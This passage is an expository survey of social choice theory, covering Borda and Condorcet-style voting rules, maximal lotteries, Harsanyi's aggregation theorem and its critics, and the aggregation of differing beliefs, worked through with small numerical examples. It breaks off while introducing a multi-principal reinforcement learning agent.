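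This explains how c can win the 100-voter election although 60 voters prefer b to c. All 60 rank b directly above c. Of the 40 who prefer c to b, 25 rank a between them, so the Borda count gives their preference double weight. The total weight is 25 × 2 + 15 = 65 for c and 60 for b. As Maskin points out, this amounts to an interpersonal comparison, since one person's two-place preference cancels two people's one-place preferences. The axioms together imply this comparison, although none of them refers to interpersonal comparisons.

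The argument is weaker when someone can choose which options to add. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, z comes directly below x on every ballot. It could be a slightly worse copy of x that x's supporters nominated to raise x's score. The 45 voters would then rank z between x and y only because z resembles x, so z's position would be little evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y. Maskin argues in its defence that a society often adopts a rule long before it knows what the options will be. That supports assuming the spectator is ignorant if the options arise independently of the rule, but not if people nominate options with the rule in mind.

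Modified independence alone does not single out the Borda count. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) studies other rules that satisfy it, and Maskin reports that one of these rules meets every axiom except ranking consistency. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan's *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025) extends it to finite electorates with a new axiom that limits how much a small change in voters' preferences can affect the result.

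*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow's independence condition in a different way and adds five other axioms. Together, the six axioms single out a rule called Split Cycle. In the 100-voter election, Split Cycle picks b, as minimax does. So even theorists who agree that Arrow's condition is too strong can favor rules that pick different winners.

### Maximal lotteries and merging electorates

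Borda's and Condorcet's approaches also differ when groups merge. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups choose the same outcome, they also choose it when they vote together. The Borda count satisfies this because the two groups' points add up. But no rule that picks options outright and always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy it, as an example with nine voters shows.

Suppose six of nine voters form a balanced cycle, with two voters for each of the rankings a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c. An anonymous and neutral rule that picks options outright must declare a three-way tie among these six. The other three voters rank the options a, b, c; a, b, c; and b, a, c, so a is their Condorcet winner. Since a wins or ties in both groups, population-consistency requires it to be among the winners when all nine vote together. But among all nine, b beats both a and c by 5 to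 4. Minimax picks b, while the Borda count picks a, with 20 points to b's 19.

Lotteries remove the conflict. The maximal lottery for the first group gives each option probability one-third, and the second group chooses a with certainty. The two groups no longer agree on an outcome, so population-consistency doesn't apply and the merged group can choose b.

Brandl and colleagues combine this axiom with composition-consistency, which concerns clones, options that are next to each other on every ballot. Adding clones of one option must not change the probability of any other option, and the clones must split their probability in the proportions they would have if they were the only options. Maximal lotteries satisfy this axiom, but the Borda count violates it in the example with 45 and 55 voters, where x and z are clones. The maximal lottery picks y for certain whether or not z is on the ballot.

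No rule that picks options outright satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Among rules that return lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy both, given some background conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove this for finite electorates in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. The conditions include anonymity, a form of continuity, and the requirement that adding a single voter can always reduce several acceptable lotteries to one. Lottery voting, in which a randomly drawn ballot decides, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency.

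If the axioms must also hold in elections with more options, they single out the probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 for a, b and c in the 100-voter election. Without that requirement, other rules are possible. For example, cubing the margins before computing the lottery gives 8/73, 64/73 and 1/73, and Brandl and colleagues note that this variant violates population-consistency only when there are four or more options. The 2026 proof requires an infinite supply of possible options, and Brandl and Brandt describe other rules that satisfy the axioms when the supply is finite.

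A second theorem, in Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), derives the same lottery from a version of Arrow's conditions. It assumes Arrow's independence, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity. The group chooses among lotteries, and its preferences must be continuous, convex and symmetric in a technical sense, but need not be transitive. If there are at least five options and the domain is varied enough, exactly one rule satisfies these conditions. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if the sum of p(x) × q(y) × m(x, y) over all pairs of options is positive. Between single options this is majority rule, which can produce cycles, but there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats, and it is the maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt argue that a group needs a best choice but not a full ranking.

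The theorem severely restricts individual preferences by requiring each person to prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better outcome. Ana, who ranks tea above coffee above milk, was indifferent between coffee and a one-in-five chance of tea with milk otherwise. Under this restriction, she and anyone else with the same ranking would have to be indifferent when the chance of tea is one in two. Brandl and Brandt accept that this leaves no room for strength of individual preference, which is the information Maskin weakened Arrow's independence to include. Excluding it allows their theorem to keep Arrow's independence.

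### Whether a group should choose by lottery

Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of democracy. They find a lottery more reasonable for coworkers deciding every day where to have lunch. Over many draws, each option comes up about as often as its probability implies, so nobody has much at stake in any single draw. The probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. The 100 voters could divide a grant among three projects by giving them 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 of the money, with no chance involved. For the theorem to apply, people would have to value mixtures of projects in the way it assumes, which excludes diminishing returns.

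Maximal lotteries use chance sparingly. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins for certain. Lottery voting, by contrast, randomizes in almost every election, and in the 100-voter election it would give a, b and c probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. But in a two-option vote the majority's choice is the Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries do nothing for a permanent minority in such votes.

The lottery breaks even only before the draw. If it selects c, 60 of the 100 voters would rather have b, and if it selects a, 70 would rather have c. Picking b outright doesn't avoid this problem, because 55 voters would rather have a. In a cycle, whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. The lottery's main drawback is that it has a 2/7 probability of selecting a, the option with the largest defeat and the fewest Borda points. For a one-time decision with high stakes, this seems a good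 reason to prefer minimax or the Borda count.

The probabilities can also change in surprising ways. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example where two of three voters prefer option A to option B, so B has zero probability. Adding a third option creates a cycle and raises B's probability to one-third. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small shift in the population's makeup can change the lottery even if every majority still prefers the same option.

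May's theorem therefore extends to three or more options in several incompatible ways. Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge that Maskin's theorem may also count as an extension of May's, and they leave open which set of axioms is preferable. The 100 voters get b, c or a draw, depending on which set is used.

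## Harsanyi's theorem: why group utility must be a weighted sum

The voting rules above work from rankings. Harsanyi assumed a richer profile, in which each person's entry covers preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. His 1955 theorem narrows the possible rules to one family of formulas. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey expected-utility theory, so person i has expected-utility numbers uᵢ.
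- The group's preferences over the same lotteries obey it too, so the group has expected-utility numbers W.
- Pareto indifference applies to lotteries: if everyone is indifferent between two of them, so is the group.

It follows that W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c for some weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c, which has no effect on the ranking.

Harsanyi had in mind an individual who sets personal tastes aside and ranks outcomes from a moral point of view, so the group's preferences need not come from a meeting or a vote. The premises take the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not extend to ordinary uncertainty, where people may disagree about how likely things are.

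### The proof

Pareto indifference constrains the group's preferences mainly through lotteries. People who disagree are rarely all indifferent between the same two outcomes, but it is easy to construct two lotteries between which they are all indifferent. Suppose Ana and Ben face four outcomes, with Ana's utility listed first: N gives (0, 0), X gives (1, 0), Y gives (0, 1) and Z gives (0.4, 0.4). The zero point of the group's scale is arbitrary, so let W(N) = 0.

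Now take a lottery with a 0.4 chance of X, a 0.4 chance of Y and a 0.2 chance of N. It gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.4 each, which is exactly what they get from Z. Both are indifferent between the lottery and Z, so the group must be indifferent too:

W(Z) = 0.4 × W(X) + 0.4 × W(Y).

Once the group has utilities for X and Y, its utility for Z is fixed. The method also works when the two people's utilities add up to more than 1. If T gives (0.8, 0.7), a coin toss between T and N gives (0.4, 0.35), the same utilities as a lottery with chances of 0.4 for X, 0.35 for Y and 0.25 for N. So half of W(T) equals 0.4 × W(X) + 0.35 × W(Y), and W(T) = 0.8 × W(X) + 0.7 × W(Y). In each case W is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, with W(X) as Ana's weight and W(Y) as Ben's.

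The general proof doesn't need such convenient outcomes. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin argue essentially as follows. They replace each lottery p with the list of everyone's expected utilities, (u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)). If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. W(p) is therefore a function F of the list alone.

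Next, mix two lotteries p and q, with probability λ on p. By expected-utility theory, each person's utility for the mixture is λuᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)uᵢ(q), and the group's is λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q). If a is the list for p and b is the list for q, then

F(λa + (1 − λ)b) = λF(a) + (1 − λ)F(b).

If you mix two lists in equal parts, the value of F at the mixture is the average of its values at the two lists, and the corresponding weighted average applies for every other proportion. A function like this has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a constant.

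Nothing so far makes the weights positive. A group that gave Ben a weight of −1, and so preferred whatever was worse for him, could still satisfy Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows how stronger conditions fix the signs. If the group must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. Under the strong Pareto principle, every weight is positive. If Ben prefers one lottery to another and everyone else is indifferent, the group must share his preference, which it does only if his weight is positive.

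This last step assumes that such a pair of lotteries exists for each person, a condition called Independent Prospects. Karni and Weymark (2024) say in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi assumed this implicitly. Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that his original proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to write a variety of new proofs. Without Independent Prospects, group utility is still a weighted sum, but the weights may not be unique.

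### Why other formulas fail

A coin toss between X and Y gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both prefer it to Z, which gives each of them 0.4. The table compares groups that each maximize the expected value of a different formula.

| Formula | X | Y | Toss between X and Y | Z | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | Z |
| Smaller of the two utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Z |
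| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | Z |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | the toss |
| Three times Ana's plus Ben's | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | the toss |

The first three formulas reward equality between the two people, and the toss always ends unequally. A group that uses any of them therefore chooses Z, even though both members prefer the toss. Formulas that reward inequality can lead the group to choose the toss when both members prefer the alternative. For example, a sum of squares gives the toss a score of 1 and an outcome of (0.6, 0.6) a score of only 0.72.

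The group could instead multiply its two members' *expected* utilities, which gives 0.25 for the toss and 0.16 for Z. It would then agree with its members about the toss but violate expected-utility theory. X and Y both score 0, so the theory requires the group to value a toss between them the same as either one, but the group strictly prefers the toss. Peitler and Schlag similarly point out that group preferences that obey expected-utility theory can't produce Nash's bargaining solution.

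*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum. So a formula far from a weighted sum, such as the product, must sometimes go against unanimous preferences by more than a trivial amount.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* points out that, even before anyone chooses the weights, adding utility across people means a benefit to a million people must be a million times as good as the same benefit to one of them, if that person is representative of the rest. Many people who value giving one person a bednet don't value giving out a million bednets a million times as much. To keep that attitude, they have to reject one of the theorem's premises.

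### What the weights depend on

Ana's utilities for tea, coffee and milk were 1, 0.2 and 0, and Ben's were 0, 0.9 and 1. As the first section showed, the drink with the largest total depends on the units. If we double Ana's numbers, we have to halve her weight to keep the group's preferences the same.

We therefore can't tell from a weight how much a person counts until we know the unit of that person's utility. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes, we can even absorb the weights into the utilities and write the result as an unweighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, whichever units we choose.

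The weights may not be unique even after we fix the units. Suppose Cal and Ana have the same utilities. Then giving them weights of 1 and 1 produces the same group preferences as 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. If two people's preferences are exactly opposed and both use a scale from 0 to 1, only the difference between their weights matters. Independent Prospects excludes these cases, but it requires more outcomes than people, so a hundred people comparing two answers cannot satisfy it.

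Another gap is that the theorem concerns a single preference profile, so it allows the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences change. Börgers and Choo (2017) note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could nearly ignore people whose preferences show "bad taste", or protect a minority by giving extra weight to someone whose preferences are very unlike everyone else's. Sen objected that a proper derivation of utilitarianism would determine the weights independently of the utilities being added.

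Mongin answered by extending the theorem to many profiles. He added the condition that the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two, and showed that the weights must then be the same for every profile. d'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights from a form of anonymity under which (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. But the profiles in these results contain utility numbers, so doubling Ana's numbers creates a new profile with the same weights. The results therefore take the comparison between her unit of utility and Ben's as an input.

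### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, first published in 1953. In it, an observer ranks outcomes while imagining an equal chance of being each member of the group. To compare the drinks, the observer considers being Ana with tea or Ben with tea, each with probability one-half, and does the same for coffee and milk. An observer who was certain of being Ana would rank the lotteries as she does. An observer who obeys expected-utility theory then ranks the drinks by the average of the two utilities.

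But the observer still has to put Ana's and Ben's utilities on one scale. Ana's preferences determine how the observer ranks tea against coffee in her position, but not whether getting tea instead of milk as Ana is a larger gain than getting milk instead of tea as Ben. Two observers can both be impartial between Ana and Ben and still disagree about this. An observer who thinks Ana's gain is twice as large uses 2, 0.4 and 0 for her, which gives totals of 2, 1.3 and 1, and chooses tea. One who thinks Ben's gain is twice as large doubles his numbers instead, which gives totals of 1, 2 and 2, so coffee and milk tie.

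Harsanyi assumed that all observers would have the same preferences about being particular people in particular situations, which *Fair Utilitarianism* describes as a much disputed assumption. Mongin (2001) argues in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics* that without it, different observers arrive at different weighted formulas. Critics, including Weithman (2025) in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also dispute Harsanyi's assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone.

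### Choosing a common unit

One could instead compare utilities directly. The weights then work like exchange rates between one person's utility and another's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that choosing such a rate involves picking a change in probabilities that everyone regards as an improvement and treating it as one unit of utility for each person.

For Ana and Ben, such a change could be replacing a lottery between tea and milk with coffee for certain. If the lottery gives a 12 percent chance of tea, the change raises Ana's expected utility from 0.12 to 0.2 and Ben's from 0.88 to 0.9. Ana's gain is four times Ben's, so to count the gains as equal, we have to give Ben four times Ana's weight. Other starting lotteries imply other weights.

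| Chance of tea in the lottery | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's weight to Ben's | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 to 4 | milk |
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 | coffee |
| 18% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 to 1 | tea |

Both people welcome the change in every row, but each row leads to a different drink. Caradonna and Raines conclude that the weights are undetermined because many units are valid, and that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations. Their approach also covers units defined as equal proportional gains over the worst outcome, and adding the resulting utilities gives the same ranking as Nash's product.

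### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism puts everyone's utility on the same scale by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, then adds the utilities with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. They mainly weaken Arrow's independence axiom, so that the group can respond to the strength of people's preferences.

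Börgers and Choo reach the same rule more simply. They assume Harsanyi's framework with a Pareto principle and add three axioms about the exchange rates between people's chances of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Separability requires the rate between Ana and Ben to depend only on their own preferences, so no one gets extra weight for having unusual preferences. An option is redundant if everyone considers it equivalent to some lottery over the other options. Invariance requires the rates to stay the same when people change their minds about which lottery a redundant option is equivalent to. With enough options, this forces each person's weight to be the same whatever that person prefers, so the planner can't give people less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal.

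Börgers and Choo's theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They consider this reasonable, since there are probably far more possible income tax codes than US citizens.

Karni and Weymark show that everyone's weight must be equal by adding only one axiom to the version of Harsanyi's premises with the strong Pareto principle and Independent Prospects. They measure the strength of a preference on the scale from 0 to 1. Under their axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength about a pair of lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent. Suppose moving from one lottery to the other raises Ana's utility by 0.1, lowers Ben's by 0.1, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. By Harsanyi's theorem, group utility changes by 0.1 × w₁ − 0.1 × w₂. The axiom requires this change to be zero, so the two weights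 are equal. Independent Prospects guarantees that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people.

The proof is short because the axiom contains the interpersonal comparison. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ, and they defend this as an ethical judgment. That judgment may be reasonable for a public body that shouldn't inquire into how deeply each citizen feels, but it is harder to accept when one person is nearly indifferent among the options and another has a great deal at stake.

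Another weakness, which Börgers and Choo point out, is that small changes in people's preferences can cause a jump in the group's. Suppose one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, these represent the same group preferences over lotteries as totals of 1, 2 and 1, but at ε = 0 the group is indifferent among all three options. This is a weak reason to prefer a rival rule, because the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no continuous rule for combining such preferences is anonymous and also respects unanimity.

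A more practical problem is that the scale depends on which options we include. Suppose someone adds a peanut drink to the list. Ana likes it as much as coffee, but Ben is allergic, and it is far worse for him than tea, with a utility of −9 on his old scale. When we rescale his utilities to run from 0 to 1, tea, coffee and milk get 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Their group totals are now 1.9, 1.19 and 1, so the group switches from coffee to tea, although neither person's preferences among these drinks have changed. The peanut drink makes Ben's range of utilities ten times as wide, so after rescaling, his preferences among the other drinks count for only a tenth as much as before.

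Peitler and Schlag distinguish two ways to choose the options that set the scale. One uses only the available options, so preferences about unavailable outcomes can't affect the result. The other uses every possible outcome, so removing some options can't change how the group ranks the rest. They prove a uniqueness theorem for each version. Arrow's framework requires both kinds of independence, but no rule that meets Peitler and Schlag's other axioms satisfies both.

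They illustrate the difference with a case from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, while the fifth dies of an illness under x and is cured under y. If utilities are scaled using only x and y, each of the four children's preference for one more toy counts as much as the fifth's preference for staying alive, so x wins by 4 to 1. With only two options, this scaling always reduces to majority rule, because everyone who isn't indifferent has a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other.

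If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children would die, the extra toy is worth almost nothing by comparison, and y wins. But someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible, including ones nobody can choose. If a peanut drink counts as possible, it reduces Ben's influence even when it isn't on the menu.

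## Objections to Harsanyi's premises and to calling the result utilitarian

Even if everyone agrees on how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Ben's, the group is still maximizing a sum of expected-utility numbers, which describe people's choices among lotteries. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up well-being, or how well people's lives go for them. In the 1970s Sen objected that Harsanyi had never connected these numbers to well-being. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, he wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". The economist John Weymark developed the objection in a survey, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

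### Does the sum measure well-being?

Suppose well-being has its own scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Well-being is then the square of utility, which is a curved function.

| | Ana's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Second outcome | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

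A classical utilitarian chooses the first outcome, and Harsanyi's group chooses the second. The square root reflects people's caution about risk. Ana prefers a certain well-being of 36 to a coin toss between 100 and 0. The toss has a higher expected well-being, 50, but its expected utility is only 5, while the certain option has a utility of 6.

This group adds the square roots of its members' well-being, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, conclude that the theorem links the group's attitude toward inequality to its members' attitude toward risk. The sum of utilities is utilitarian if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and prioritarian if they should be cautious.

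Weymark also objected that the group's formula is a plain weighted sum only because Harsanyi chose a convenient way to write the preferences down. Expected-utility theory starts from a ranking of lotteries, and the cube of Ana's expected utility ranks them exactly as her expected utility does. If we describe her preferences with the cubed numbers, the group's formula is no longer a plain weighted sum.

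Harsanyi thought Sen was quibbling about words. If the group should maximize a sum of expected-utility numbers, he saw no reason not to call those numbers welfare. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees that this missed Sen's point, but argues that the point has no definite content. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but nothing fixed how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to define the scale by choices among lotteries. With that definition, the theorem establishes a weighted form of utilitarianism if its premises hold.

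Whether this works depends on whether we can measure gains in well-being without lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several methods. One is to find how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. Another is to count the just-noticeable steps between two levels of pleasure. Greaves objects to proposals of the second kind because the number of steps may not match how much a change matters. Many small steps could separate two states that we would ordinarily consider almost equally good.

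But another method on the list avoids both problems by having people compare changes directly, for example by judging whether moving from 36 to 100 is a bigger improvement than moving from 0 to 36. Ana could say that it is and still refuse a coin toss between 0 and 100 when she could have 36 for certain. That view seems perfectly intelligible. Greaves shows that Sen's objection relies on such judgments, but not that people can't make them.

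The philosopher John Broome tried to ground the scale in the structure of lotteries. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, we can think of the apple's value as halfway between the values of the other two. On this account, a ranking alone doesn't fully describe the preferences, because it leaves out the operation of mixing outcomes into lotteries. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this operation, but finds no compelling ethical reason to let it fix the scale. He argues that a second proposal of Broome's adds a separate comparison of how strong preferences are, which expected-utility theory doesn't contain.

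Fleurbaey and Mongin take the opposite approach to Greaves. They grant Sen an independent scale of well-being and derive its connection with utility. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the same ranking follows a weighted sum of expected-utility numbers.

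If one unit of well-being moves from Ben to Ana, total well-being stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too. Ana's weighted gain in utility therefore equals Ben's weighted loss. If Ben goes from 50 to 49, his loss is the same whether Ana goes from 10 to 11 or from 90 to 91, so her gain must be the same in both cases. Each unit of well-being thus adds a fixed amount to her utility, which rules out the curve in the example. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then maximize a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal. The proof assumes that outcomes vary continuously and that each person's well-being can vary independently of the others'.

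The argument depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries. If people are cautious in the way the square root describes, no extension of the classical utilitarian's ranking satisfies the premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that Harsanyi could hardly reject the assumption, since he imposed the same conditions on every observer. That is a fair point about Harsanyi, but someone who thinks it is reasonable to be cautious about one's own well-being can conclude that classical utilitarianism conflicts with the premises. Greaves rejects the approach for a different reason. If "well-being" has no independent scale, the symbols that Fleurbaey and Mongin add to represent it are uninterpreted mathematics. A defender of Harsanyi can't use both replies, because Fleurbaey and Mongin assume the independent scale that Greaves's reply denies.

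### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group's own preferences obey expected-utility theory. In a case like his, Ana and Ben have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. Giving it to Ana yields utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to Ben yields (0, 1). If the group considers these outcomes equally good, expected-utility theory requires it to consider a coin toss between them just as good as either. But many people think the toss is better than handing the medicine to Ana, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

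Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the fair method was to draw lots, because it puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the second reason, since a corrupt official may hand out later doses badly too. The first reason is harder for him, because it would apply even if everyone trusted the official.

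Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries have no such value. He added that even if they did, there has already been a natural one, since people's genes and life histories are largely a matter of luck. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". A policy of randomly reassigning everyone's genes would not be morally better than leaving them alone. Also, if a toss is better than giving Ana the medicine, the same reasoning seems to call for another toss after she wins, and so on forever.

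Epstein and Segal work out what happens if the group takes Diamond's side. They keep the strong Pareto principle and continuity, but replace the independence axiom for the group with two others. Suppose the group is indifferent between two lotteries. Under mixture symmetry, it must also be indifferent between mixing them one-third to two-thirds and mixing them two-thirds to one-third. Under randomization preference, it must strictly prefer an even mixture to either lottery if some members prefer the first and others prefer the second. The group must then maximize a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example for two people with positive utilities is

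λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = ½, giving Ana the medicine scores ½. The toss gives each person an expected utility of ½ and scores ¾. If λ were 1, the formula would be the square of u₁ + u₂, which ranks lotteries exactly as Harsanyi's sum does.

To stop the repeated tossing, Epstein and Segal let the group consider the chances people had in the past. In one of their examples, Ana and Ben must divide one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health gives a person 10 units of utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The group maximizes the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. If Ana wins the toss, however, the plan gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving Ben all the money would yield 10 × 3 = 30, so a group that recalculated without considering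 the past would abandon the plan.

Epstein and Segal's group instead keeps counting the half of the plan that didn't happen, in which Ben won. Across both halves, the plan gives each person an average of 7, for a product of 49. Giving Ben all the money after Ana wins would lower her average to 6 and raise his to 7.5, for a product of only 45, so the group keeps its promise. It rejects a second toss for the medicine for the same reason, since tossing again only when Ana won would raise Ben's chance to three in four.

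The drawback is that two groups with the same members and the same options may choose differently because of what might have happened earlier. Epstein and Segal find this natural, since a fair procedure ought to bind those who took part in it. They also agree with Harsanyi that nature's lottery can make another one unnecessary. But their model doesn't specify when to start counting chances, so it can't settle Harsanyi's question about the biological lottery, which is whether someone born with an illness has already had a fair chance of health.

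In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome defended a different reply, which keeps expected-utility theory and includes fairness in the description of outcomes. "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Ana gets it because an official picked her" then count as different outcomes. Suppose losing without having had a chance is bad for Ben by 0.2 units. Giving Ana the medicine without a toss results in (1, −0.2), a sum of 0.8, while the toss results in a sum of 1 whoever wins. The group can therefore prefer the toss and still maximize a sum.

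This creates several problems. It requires unfair treatment to be bad for somebody. If unfair treatment makes no difference to anyone's utility, everyone is indifferent between the two ways Ana can get the medicine, and by Pareto indifference the group must be too. The theorem also needs preferences over every lottery, including one that is certain to produce "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss". No such lottery can exist, because if Ana is certain to get the medicine, the toss wasn't fair.

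The most serious problem with redescription is that it could make almost any formula consistent with the theorem. An egalitarian could say that inequality itself harms people, subtract that harm from their utilities, and then choose equal outcomes by maximizing a sum. The theorem excludes very little unless something limits which features can be included in the description of an outcome.

Harsanyi thought that people who want more equality than the sum provides should give up his Pareto condition, not expected-utility theory. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to give up the condition, since everyone can prefer the less equal option.

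### When people disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities, but they may disagree if the outcome depends on the weather instead of the coin. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 percent and Ben thinks it is 10 percent. The group assigns rain probability r, gives Ana and Ben weights a and b, and has a utility of 0 when both of them get 0.

Ana thinks rain is 90 percent likely, and Ben thinks it is 10 percent likely. A bet gives Ana 1 unit of utility if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while Ben gets 0 either way. Ana is indifferent between this bet and a lottery with an agreed 90 percent chance of the same prize. Ben is indifferent too, since neither affects him. By Pareto indifference, the group must also be indifferent, so r × a = 0.9 × a, where r is the group's probability of rain and a is Ana's weight. Unless a is zero, the group must share Ana's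 belief about rain. Swapping their roles gives r × b = 0.1 × b, so the group must share Ben's belief unless his weight, b, is zero. The group can't hold both beliefs, so it must give at least one person zero weight.

Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that if people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, a group with its own probabilities and utilities can't respect all their unanimous preferences without letting one person dictate.

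Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that a group should not have to follow every unanimous preference. They imagine two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each of them, losing is worth −4, and not fighting is worth 0. If each is 90 percent sure of winning, his expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so both want to fight. But one of them must lose, so their utilities will add up to −3 whoever wins. Their unanimity is called spurious because they both want the duel only as a result of their conflicting beliefs about who will win.

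It can happen in politics too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of an amendment that some people favour and others oppose, where each side believes it has the support of more than two-thirds of voters. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because everyone expects to win under it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. With equal weights, the group in the weather example would put the chance of rain at 50 percent. It would also stop the duel, since the total is −3 at any probability. This approach treats tastes and beliefs differently, which Mongin and d'Aspremont defend by arguing that people are sovereign over their tastes but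 may be wrong about the facts. The approach also lets the group overrule people about risks they have willingly taken. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's beliefs should get, so someone still has to judge who is better informed.

### An agent whose weights shift

Unanimity, even when spurious, matters in practice when people need each other's consent. Two people considering sharing an AI system will each judge the arrangement by their own beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) study such a system in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They require its policy to be Pareto optimal when each person's expected utility is calculated from that person's own beliefs, so no other policy may raise one person's expected utility without lowering the other's.

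Suppose the agent will observe tomorrow's weather and then choose between (1, 0), which is best for Ana, and (0, 1), which is best for Ben. It starts with equal weights and maximizes the sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Ana gives rain a 90 percent chance and Ben gives it 10 percent, so choosing Ana's outcome after rain adds 0.9 to the sum, while choosing Ben's adds only 0.1. The agent therefore favours Ana if it rains and, by the same calculation, Ben if it stays dry. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from this policy, compared with 0.5 if the agent tossed a coin regardless of the weather.

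In general, after a series of observations h, the agent maximizes

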